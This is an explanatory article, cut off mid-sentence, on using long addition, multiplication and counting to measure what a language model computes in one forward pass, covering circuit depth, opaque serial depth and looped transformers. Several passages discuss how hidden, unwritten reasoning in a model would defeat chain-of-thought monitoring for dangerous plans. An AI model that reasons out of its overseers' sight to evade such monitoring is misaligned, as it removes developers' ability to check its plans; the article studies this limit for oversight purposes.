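# Multi-digit arithmetic and counting as tests of what a language model can compute in one forward pass

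## One forward pass, intermediate tokens, and why sums and counts are used as tests

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each run is called a forward pass. Long addition, long multiplication and counting are used to test how much a model can work out in one pass, because a person does each of them in steps, and larger problems take more steps.

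The standard demonstration gives a model the same problem with and without room to write out its working. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, gave GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply, with five solved problems in the prompt as a pattern. GPT-4 got 4% right when it had to give only the product, and 77% when it wrote out the working first. For five-digit numbers, the figures were 0% and 44%. The working follows long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it would be 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total, 408. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought (CoT). A direct answer is one given without a chain of thought, hidden reasoning or tools such as a calculator. One prompt for a direct answer, in an earlier paper from the same group, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*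 (2023), reads "Do not break the problem down, directly produce the answer."

Newer models do much better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured thirteen models' direct accuracy on four-digit products and found a range from 31.5% to 99.3%. They write that five-digit products are still beyond frontier models without a chain of thought. In an informal test reported in *LLM Mental Math* in June 2026, the blogger sanand0 found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got seven products, up to nine digits by nine, right in all five attempts. This is evidence about direct answers only if none of the three models used hidden reasoning first.

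Developers look for dangerous plans partly by reading what a model writes before it answers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this check would fail if a model reasoned extensively without writing any of it down. Arithmetic is very different from planning, but it is a useful test of unwritten reasoning because its steps can be counted.

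### What happens inside a pass

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each position in the text keeps its own vector, called the residual stream, through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

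In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from earlier positions to later ones. In "38 + 25 =", it can add information from the vectors at the 8 and the 5 to the vector at the equals sign. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a block of artificial neurons that then processes each position separately, and could in principle turn "an 8 and a 5" into "write 3, carry 1". After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores.

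So information travels rightwards through attention and upwards through the layers, but never downwards. Suppose that layer 30, at the equals sign, works out that the units column produces a carry. Layer 31 can use this result at that position and every later one, because the software keeps earlier positions' activations in memory. Layer 5 cannot use it at any position, so the result comes too late if the next step of the calculation needs machinery that training happened to put there.

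A model can get around this limit by writing the result down as a token. The token becomes part of the next pass's input, where every layer can use it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat written tokens as the only route in a transformer from later layers back to earlier ones. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation that fits between two points a person can read, such as one output token and the next. Writing a token reduces thousands of numbers to a single choice from the vocabulary, but that is enough to record a carry, which is either 0 or 1.

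### Serial depth and parallel width

Someone who adds 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 by keeping a running total does seven additions, and each has to wait for the one before. Four people could instead each add one pair at the same time and get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two of them could then add those results in pairs to get 9 and 22, and one could add these to get 31. This method also takes seven additions, but only three rounds. Serial depth is the number of rounds, which is seven for the running total and three for the pairs. Parallel width is how much happens within a round.

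A forward pass can do many computations in parallel (its width) but only a limited number in sequence (its depth). Thousands of neurons in each layer work at once, at every position of the prompt, but the number of layers is fixed when the developer designs the model (94 in Qwen3-235B, one of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested). A longer problem adds positions but not layers. A chain of thought adds depth because each written token involves a further pass, which starts from the first layer with the earlier results in its input.

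Adding eight numbers with a running total takes seven steps, but the example shows that fewer are enough. A limit on depth prevents a model from doing a task only if even the shortest way of arranging the steps is too long for the model. Addition, multiplication and counting can be arranged in much shorter ways than those taught at school. Other problems probably can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in an uncertain environment, which, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve in general.

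### A direct answer is usually several passes

The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and the model has to write them one token after another. In the data that Deng and colleagues used to train the small model GPT-2, the answer to a four-by-four-digit problem takes 9 tokens and the written working takes another 46. For nine-by-nine-digit problems, the counts are 19 and 246. A "direct" answer to the smaller problem therefore takes nine forward passes. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that each digit depends on the digits before it. The answer's own digits therefore act as intermediate tokens, though rather poor ones.

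How much intermediate tokens help depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. Compare 4444 + 5555 = 9999 with 4444 + 5556 = 10000. The first digit of the answer depends on the last column, so the model has to work out the whole chain of carries in the first pass, before it has written any digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, note that long addition runs from right to left, while models write from left to right. Once the model has written "10", the rest is easier. The thousands column sums to 9 and shows a 0, so it must have received a carry from the hundreds. The hundreds column also sums to 9, so it must have received a carry too, and its digit is also 0. When the next column doesn't sum to 9, the digits already written don't show whether it receives a carry, and the model has to work that out from the columns further right. Some researchers avoid this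 difficulty by reversing the digits. Deng and colleagues train GPT-2 to read 12 × 34 as 2 1 × 4 3 and to write 408 as 8 0 4, units first. In a sum written this way, the model can work out each carry from the previous column and the digit written for it, so each pass has little to do.

Each line of written working is itself a small direct answer, and can be wrong in the same way. In a transcript from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 in writing and gets both rows right, 558 and 4340. It then adds them to get 4858 instead of 4898, even though the sum requires no carrying.

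The number of passes also depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats digits. Qwen and Gemma models use a separate token for each digit. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, according to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), have tokens for longer strings such as "147". GPT-5's tokenizer, as Bie and colleagues describe it, cuts a number into groups of three from the left and leaves any remaining one or two digits as a last group, so 7305840 (the product of 1668 and 4380) becomes 730, 584 and 0. Writing this number takes seven passes with single-digit tokens and three with GPT-5's tokenizer. The groups also don't always line up with the places where commas would go. The token 584 stands for 5,840 in 7305840 but for 584,000 in 584000, and the model can determine which only from the number of digits that follow.

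Tokenization also complicates counting the letters in a word. A model receives "strawberry" as one token or a few, rather than as individual letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from its training text which letters each token contains.

A question strictly tests a single forward pass only if its answer is one token. According to Bie and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues kept to this case when they looked for the circuits behind addition in Llama models, choosing sums whose operands and result each fit in one three-digit token. Counting suits the strict test well because most counts people ask for are short numbers. Long sums and products have answers of several tokens, so accuracy on them measures a short chain of passes.

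Getting a direct answer from a recent model takes some care. Baherwani and colleagues tell the models to answer immediately with just the number, switch off the reasoning setting and, where the provider allows it, begin the reply themselves with "Answer:" so the next token must start the number. Without this last measure, models often fail to follow the instructions. When told to write only a sequence of counting numbers before the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of its replies and Opus 4.6 in roughly 90%. Discarding those replies only partly fixes the measurement, because models tend to reason aloud on harder problems, so the problems that remain are easier.

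### Why sums and counts, and what a failure might mean

Arithmetic problems have exact answers that a program can check, and a researcher can make them harder by adding one digit or one carry while leaving everything else alone. Researchers can also keep generating new problems. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, all of which Bolton and colleagues tested, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. No training text contains more than a tiny fraction of the pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so memory cannot explain success at that length. Results on word problems are harder to interpret. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) observes that *GSM8K*, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, mixes language understanding, planning and computation, and a wrong final answer does not show which of them failed.

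A large supply of test problems matters because a single transcript is weak evidence of what a model can do. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked for 378 × 64 five times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and got the correct answer, 24,192, four times. Someone who saw only one reply could have concluded either that the model can do this multiplication or that it can't.

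Finally, sums and counts are useful tests because their algorithms are known. For any sum, a researcher can write down every column sum and carry, look for these quantities inside the network, and compare the model's mistakes with those a missed carry would cause.

From all this comes a tempting inference. Accuracy falls as the numbers get longer; the school method needs more steps for longer numbers; the model has a fixed number of layers; therefore it has run out of serial steps. The weak link is the second premise, for the reason that the eight numbers illustrate. And length changes more than the number of steps, which leaves room for at least four other explanations:

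- Training may have missed a solution that the layers have room for: in UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a two-layer model that had failed completely under standard training reached 99% once researchers added a training objective for running sums.
- Noise may do the damage, since a model that errs on each column with a chance of 1% gets about 82% of twenty-column sums right and 37% of hundred-column sums, whatever its depth.
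- The model may rely on a stock of rules of thumb, an explanation that Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report in their survey, and have no rule that covers the case.
- Tokenization may present the digits in chunks that do not line up, so that the model adds the wrong ones together.

These explanations can be tested because they make different predictions. If depth is the obstacle, accuracy should collapse beyond a certain problem size, and adding layers should raise that size. Adding layers had no such effect in UChicago Computer Science's *why cant powerful llms learn multiplication*, where models with two to twelve layers all stayed under 1% on four-digit products after standard training. If independent noise is the cause, accuracy should decline steadily, with no sudden drop. If tokenization is the cause, errors should follow the boundaries between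 chunks of digits and change when those boundaries move. Bolton and colleagues, for instance, put spaces between the digits to make Llama 3 process them one at a time. If a rule is missing, the model should fail on particular kinds of problem, including short ones. A model may have several of these problems at once.

### Looking inside: probes and patching

Accuracy alone often cannot separate the explanations, so researchers also examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer. They train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict one quantity from these activations. To test whether a model represents a carry, they might collect its activation vectors at the equals sign in layer 15 for several thousand sums, label each sum by whether its units column carries, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe labels the remaining sums correctly,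 the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it, as Baherwani and colleagues caution about their own probes.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. The researcher runs the model on 31 + 25, where nothing carries, and on 38 + 25, where the units column does. The researcher then repeats the first run but, at a chosen layer and position, replaces the vector with its counterpart from the second run and lets the pass continue. If the answer stays at 56, the patch has not changed what the model relies on. If it becomes 66, the patch has transferred the carry but not the units digit. An answer of 63 would mean that it transferred both. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where the carry becomes available at that position, and so how many layers remain for the steps that depend on it. However, Baherwani and colleagues point out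 that a vector from an early layer may influence the later computation without itself containing the useful intermediate result.

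## How many serial steps addition, multiplication and counting need

In long addition, each digit of the sum depends on the carry from the column to its right. The carries can still be computed in fewer serial steps than one per column, by a rearrangement like the one that produced the running total of eight numbers in three rounds. Engineers call this carry lookahead and build it into computer processors.

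### Working out every carry at once

The columns are numbered from the right, starting with column 0 for the units, and the two digits in column i are aᵢ and bᵢ. The column sum, aᵢ + bᵢ, lies between 0 and 18. The carry into column i, cᵢ, is always 0 or 1, and c₀ is 0 because nothing is carried into the units column. In the school method, the answer's digit in column i is the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ, and the next carry, cᵢ₊₁, is 1 if this total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise.

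What a column does with an incoming carry depends only on its own column sum:

- A column that sums to 10 or more generates a carry. It sends one on whether or not one arrives.
- A column that sums to 9 propagates a carry. It sends one on only if one arrives.
- A column that sums to 8 or less absorbs a carry. It never sends one on.

A circuit can therefore classify all the columns at the same time, before it has computed a single carry. Let gᵢ be 1 if column i generates a carry and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be 1 if it propagates one and 0 otherwise. Then

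cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ).

The right-hand side still contains a carry. Replacing that carry with its own formula, and repeating this down to the units column, removes the carries altogether. For the carry out of the fourth column, the result is

c₄ = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀).

In words, a carry leaves the fourth column if some column generates one and all the columns to its left propagate it.

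In 4567 + 5432, all four columns sum to 9, so every column propagates and none generates. This makes c₄ 0 and the answer 9999. In 4568 + 5432, the units column sums to 10, so g₀ is 1, the last term of the formula is true, and the answer is 10000. Raising the last digit of one number by 1 changes all four digits of the answer and adds a fifth in front.

If each gate takes only two inputs, evaluating a long formula of this kind still takes several rounds. The fast way is to merge neighbouring columns into blocks. A block also generates, propagates or absorbs a carry, so a left and a right block combine by nearly the same rule as single columns:

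G = G(left) OR (P(left) AND G(right))

P = P(left) AND P(right)

For 4568 + 5432, the first round merges the thousands with the hundreds and the tens with the units. The left block propagates, because both of its columns do. The right block generates, because the units column generates a carry and the tens column passes it on. The second round merges these two blocks into one that generates a carry, so four columns take two rounds.

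Each further round doubles the length of the blocks, so n columns take about log₂(n) rounds. Twenty-digit numbers need 5 rounds, hundred-digit numbers 7 and thousand-digit numbers 10, compared with 20, 100 and 1,000 steps for the school method. During the same rounds, other gates can merge overlapping blocks to find the carries into the remaining columns. This method needs many more gates working at once.

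### Multiplication as column sums followed by an addition

Long multiplication on paper produces one row for each digit of the second factor. It is easier to see how the steps depend on each other by going through the decimal places instead. The partial product aᵢ·bⱼ belongs in column i + j (tens times hundreds gives thousands). The column sum is therefore

sₖ = the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.

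The carries then follow from right to left. The total in column k is sₖ + cₖ. Its last digit is the answer's digit, and the total divided by 10 and rounded down is the next carry, cₖ₊₁. Unlike the carries in a sum of two numbers, these can be larger than 1. For 47 × 36, the columns work out as follows:

| Column k | Partial products | sₖ | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
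| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×3 + 4×6 | 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4×3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 1692.

Most of this work can happen in parallel. No partial product depends on another, so all of them can be computed in one round. The longest column of an n-digit product contains n partial products, and adding them in pairs takes about log₂(n) rounds. The carries can be large, but splitting the column sums into their digits turns the rest of the multiplication into an ordinary addition, which can be done with carry lookahead. For example, the units digits of 12, 45 and 42 make the number 252. The tens digits, 1, 4 and 4, belong one place further left and make 1440. Adding these gives 252 + 1440 = 1692.

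Multiplying two 100-digit numbers can produce a column sum as large as 8,100, which has four digits. There are then four numbers to add instead of two, which takes one more stage of pairwise addition. The whole product fits into a few dozen rounds. The width grows quickly, from 16 partial products for four-digit factors to 10,000 for 100-digit ones.

Counting is the simplest of the three tasks. The number of r's in a text of n letters is the sum of a 1 for each r and a 0 for every other letter, so adding in pairs again takes about log₂(n) rounds. Attention can count them in a single step if the model's vectors are wide enough.

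### Circuits whose depth does not grow

Complexity theorists study how circuit depth has to grow with problem size. For addition, depth grows like log₂(n) if each gate takes a limited number of inputs, and stays constant if a gate may take any number. The formulas for c₄ and c₁₀₀ are both an OR of ANDs, though the one for c₁₀₀ has a hundred terms. With unlimited inputs per gate, one round computes all the ANDs and a second computes the OR, however long the numbers are.

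This puts the addition of two numbers in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. As n grows, the depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Chandra, Fortune and Lipton (1983) proved in *Unbounded Fan-in Circuits and Associative Functions* that constant-depth circuits can add two numbers using a number of gates almost proportional to n.

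Multiplication is not in AC0, because it contains counting as a special case. Take 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221. The fourth digit from the right is 3, the number of ones in 1011, because that column of the long multiplication adds all four digits of 1011. Inserting zeros between the digits of both numbers leaves room for counts above 9. A constant-depth circuit for multiplication could therefore also count ones. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1984) that AC0 circuits cannot even determine whether the number of ones is odd.

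Adding majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, is enough to fix this. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the original inputs are 1, for any k. A row of these gates, one for each k, counts the 1s in a single round. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates. It contains counting, multiplication and iterated addition, which means adding n numbers at once. Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2002) proved in *Uniform Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits for Division and Iterated Multiplication* that TC0 also contains division and the product of n numbers.

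### What this implies for a transformer

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that TC0 circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and log precision. Log precision means that the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, log₂ is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real models use. The theorem implies that every such transformer would fail on a problem outside TC0 once the input was long enough, unless it could write intermediate tokens.

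Addition, multiplication and counting are all in TC0, so this theorem gives no reason to expect a single pass to fail at them. But the theorem is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so it doesn't show that a transformer can do everything in TC0. A constant-depth circuit may have a depth of 60 when the model has room for only 30 rounds, and a polynomial-size circuit may need more gates than the model has neurons. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, as with the two-layer model that needed an extra training objective to learn four-digit products.

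The theory also describes how the number of serial steps grows with input length, so it settles little about any particular length. For example, a large enough lookup table could hold the answer to every twenty-digit sum and need very few serial steps.

By contrast, working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n rearrangements is probably outside TC0. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem, the composition of permutations, is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log(n). If TC0 circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though nobody has disproved it.

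Tracking cups and tracking carries both pass a small state along a chain, where each link changes it. A column that generates or absorbs a carry sends out the same carry whatever happened to its right, so the carry into any column depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't propagate. But a rearrangement of cups never erases anything, so every move in the list affects the final arrangement. Chandra, Fortune and Lipton showed that this difference decides whether a chain of operations has AC0 circuits. It does exactly when the operations contain no nontrivial group, which is a set of reversible changes like the rearrangements of the cups.

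The contrast is less sharp at the lengths researchers test. Rearrangements can be merged in pairs, like blocks of columns, so a hundred moves also take 7 rounds. A real model with dozens of layers might be able to do that many. The theorem matters only when the list is so long that a fixed stack of layers can't complete log₂(n) rounds.

### Precision as a second limit

Numerical precision can also limit what a model computes in a single pass. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how large a transformer of fixed depth must be to do arithmetic if each of its internal numbers has a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can still feasibly add two numbers, but for iterated addition and multiplication, the required size grows faster than any power of the input length. If the number of bits instead grows with the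 logarithm of the input length, a much smaller model is enough for these tasks too. In their experiments, lowering the precision also reduced accuracy on arithmetic.

The result follows the boundary between AC0 and TC0. Adding two numbers requires only yes-or-no facts about each column, which fit in a bit or two. Iterated addition and multiplication require totals that grow with the size of the problem and eventually become too large for a fixed number of bits.

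Carries involve the same tradeoff between depth and precision. Instead of merging blocks, a network can find the carry into a place by adding up all the lower places, each with its proper weight, and expressing the total in units of the current place. This total is called the carry potential, and its whole-number part is the carry. For the ten-thousands place, the carry potential is 0.9999 in 4567 + 5432 and exactly 1 in 4568 + 5432. One weighted sum replaces all the rounds of merging, but the network must be precise enough to distinguish 0.9999 from 1.

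The bfloat16 format, a 16-bit format common in language models, can distinguish 0.99 from 1 but rounds 0.999 to 1. It represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, while a column sum in the product of two four-digit numbers can reach 324. These limits don't set a maximum length for the numbers a model can handle, because it can spread a quantity over several of the thousands of numbers in its vectors. However, a shallow solution can fail on long chains of nines because of limited precision rather than too few layers.

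### Measuring the depth of real models

Saying that a model has constant depth doesn't specify how deep it is. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because each layer contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure in March 2026. They treat the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or applies a function to a single number. They define the network's depth as the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size can be at most polynomial in the model's parameter count, which rules out giant lookup tables.

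Opaque serial depth applies this count to the longest stretch of computation between two readable points. In an ordinary transformer, that stretch is a single forward pass, even when the direct answer takes nine passes.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so this layer has a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but without ReLU, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9, although most people would call this a network of two or three layers.

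The same method gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. The smallest of the four models analysed has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 serial steps to the bound. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each adds 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the token and scoring the vocabulary add 48, for a total of 4,490.

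Longer prompts hardly change this. The formula for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8·log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens adds only 40 steps. With the same gates, hundred-digit addition by carry lookahead takes 12 steps: one to add the digits in each column, one to classify the columns, seven to merge blocks, and three to turn the result into carries, add them and keep the last digits. Carrying from column to column takes 200 steps.

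| Computation | Depth |
|---|---|
| 100-digit addition, carry lookahead | 12 |
| 100-digit addition, column by column | 200 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 26 layers | at most 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 34 layers | at most 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 48 layers | at most 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 62 layers | at most 11,662 |

The 1B model's bound of 4,490 serial steps is many times what even the school method needs, but it overstates how much of an addition the model can do. Most of those steps are spent adding up long lists of products inside each layer (a sum over the 1,152 entries of the model's vector takes 11 steps by itself), and the network cannot freely use them for carries. A more cautious guess is that each layer does one useful step of the calculation. The school method would then get through 26 columns in the model's 26 layers, while lookahead would finish a hundred columns in 7. So whether depth could explain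 a failure on a hundred digits depends on which method the model has learned.

### What an upper bound leaves open

A bound of 4,490 can only show that Gemma 3 1B cannot do a task in one pass. If somebody proved that a task needs a depth of 5,000, the model could not do it. The bound doesn't show whether the model can do a task that needs a depth of 12. The model's true depth may also be far lower than the bound, because nobody can search through all equivalent circuits for the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes bounds automatically, and it gives 5,728 for the same model.

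The choice of gates matters as well. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and allow up to 10²⁶ gates. With these gates and some other savings, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. Nothing about the model has changed. For standard transformers, they give the approximation

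depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the model's vectors, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 1,976, close to the detailed count. The number of layers multiplies everything else, while d and S enter only through their logarithms. Depth measured in this way therefore mostly tracks the layer count, at least for models of the usual design.

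Greater depth does not always mean more useful reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, each of the 61 layers runs two normalization procedures that each add about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry out a calculation like a sum. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

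Their main change to the earlier measure is in which points count as readable. A token counts if the model first learned in pre-training to produce it as ordinary human-readable material, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. These conditions depend on the design and the training plan, so a developer can work out the depth before training starts. They also cover the approach of Deng and colleagues, who train a model to drop its written steps one by one. This leaves the depth unchanged because the number of layers stays the same. A model that learns to multiply this way must have found an arrangement of the steps that already fitted into the forward pass.

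### Looped models

The most direct way to give a model more depth without adding parameters is to run it through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This design is called a looped transformer, or a model with recurrent depth. Running all the layers k times multiplies the depth by k, so looping 60 layers twice gives the same depth as a stack of 120. Looping also changes what the extra depth can be used for, because an early layer runs again and can use what a later layer computed.

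The effect is much larger if all the loops share one cache of the activations from earlier positions. An early layer working on a new token can then read what a late layer computed for the previous token. This allows a chain of hidden computation to run from token to token without passing through the text, and its length grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Feeding a model's final vector back in as its next input has a similar effect, so a thousand such steps make the depth a thousand times that of one pass.

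Some designs that carry hidden information from token to token gain less serial depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that an equivalent parallel computation adds only a logarithmic amount of depth. The updates look serial but can be merged in blocks, as in carry lookahead.

Looping a model's layers would help distinguish the possible explanations for its arithmetic failures. If the model carries column by column and has too few layers, doubling its depth should roughly double the number of digits it can handle. If it uses lookahead and has too few layers, doubling its depth should roughly square that number, since 7 rounds cover 128 columns and 14 rounds cover 16,384. If it fails because of precision or a missing rule, extra loops may hardly help.

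OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, may already use this looped design, according to a report in The Information, a technology publication. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model says that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention looping. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but gives no architecture. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues criticized The Information's report and said that the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. This amounts to a confirmation, though only in Fortune's paraphrase. In a statement quoted in the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki put the depth of OpenAI's current frontier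 models "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

That may still be a real increase. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They estimate that ordinary scaling takes three to four years to double a model's depth. Sebastian Raschka, who doubts parts of the press account, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

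Subramani cites initial measurements suggesting that Astra, without a chain of thought, can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes, against two or three minutes for earlier models. He suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, so he wrote his own questions. In this less systematic test, he put 24 puzzles to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and told the models to answer at once. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. One puzzle starts with the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital furthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube only as the longest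 river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. Subramani estimates that Astra can chain four or five such steps and Sol two or three.

His tentative explanation is that looping gives a model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. Astra's accuracy fell with each added step, which fits this explanation. But Astra and Sol differ in more than their possible use of loops, and a better-trained model might recall the rarer facts more reliably. A cleaner test would train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare their direct answers as the chains get longer.

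## Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits

Carry lookahead finds every carry in a hundred-digit sum in about seven rounds, and a large model has far more layers than that. Models still get many such sums wrong. *AI-rithmetic*, published by Bie and colleagues at Google in February 2026, studies these mistakes in detail.

Each model received the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The test used 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. None of the several other prompts tried gave significantly better accuracy. The models were GPT-4o from 2024 and five from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested a second time with a tool for running code.

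The grading was lenient. A program removed the commas from the reply and accepted it if any full string of digits matched the correct sum. If the correct sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct, while "9991234000" and "1 234" counted as wrong. Formatting therefore explains few of the mistakes. But the program would also have accepted a reply in which the model wrote out its working before the answer.

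Without the code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. With the tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate because it usually wrote a short Python script. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for its own addition tests. Some of this is chance. If a model's true accuracy at some length is 80%, its score on 100 sums will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. But chance does not explain why GPT-5 did better at every third length.

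### Shifted numbers, close carries and runaway answers

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues compared the first six digits of each wrong answer with the sums for all shifts of up to ten places in either direction, so any answer to this problem that starts with 567900 counts as a misalignment. They used only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes in later digits. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

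A close carry error is a wrong carry from a column that totals 9, just too little to carry, or 10, just enough, including any carry from the right. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, so an answer in the thirties contains a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so an answer in the twenties contains one. No close carry error is possible in 199 + 199 = 398, because the units total 18 and the tens total 19. Whether an answer counts as a close carry error depends only on its first wrong digit from the left.

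Wrong carries were heavily concentrated in these borderline columns. For each wrong answer, the researchers recorded how far off the first wrong digit was and the sum of the column to its right. Digits that were one too high when that column summed to 9, or one too low when it summed to 10, were much more common than any other combination. A model that estimated the carry potential only roughly would make these mistakes, because a sum of 9 or 10 puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

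A runaway error is an answer at least 50% longer than the correct one. Some of these answers ran to thousands of digits.

Misalignments and close carries together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's mistakes are close carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's are misalignments. Finding the digits that belong in the same column is a lookup, which need not take more serial steps when the numbers are longer. Lining up the wrong digits is an error that comes before any carrying, so a shortage of serial steps for carrying could explain only a minority of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's mistakes.

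### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 60-digit number fills exactly twenty tokens, while a 61-digit number ends with a one-digit token and a 62-digit number with a two-digit token. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

To see whether other models show the same pattern, Bie and colleagues measured how strongly each model's misalignment rate repeats each time the numbers get three digits longer. They found clear repetition in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but none in the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit. They inferred Claude's tokenizer from Anthropic's token-counting service, where the count rises by one for every three digits.

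The size of the shift also tends to match the size of the tokens:
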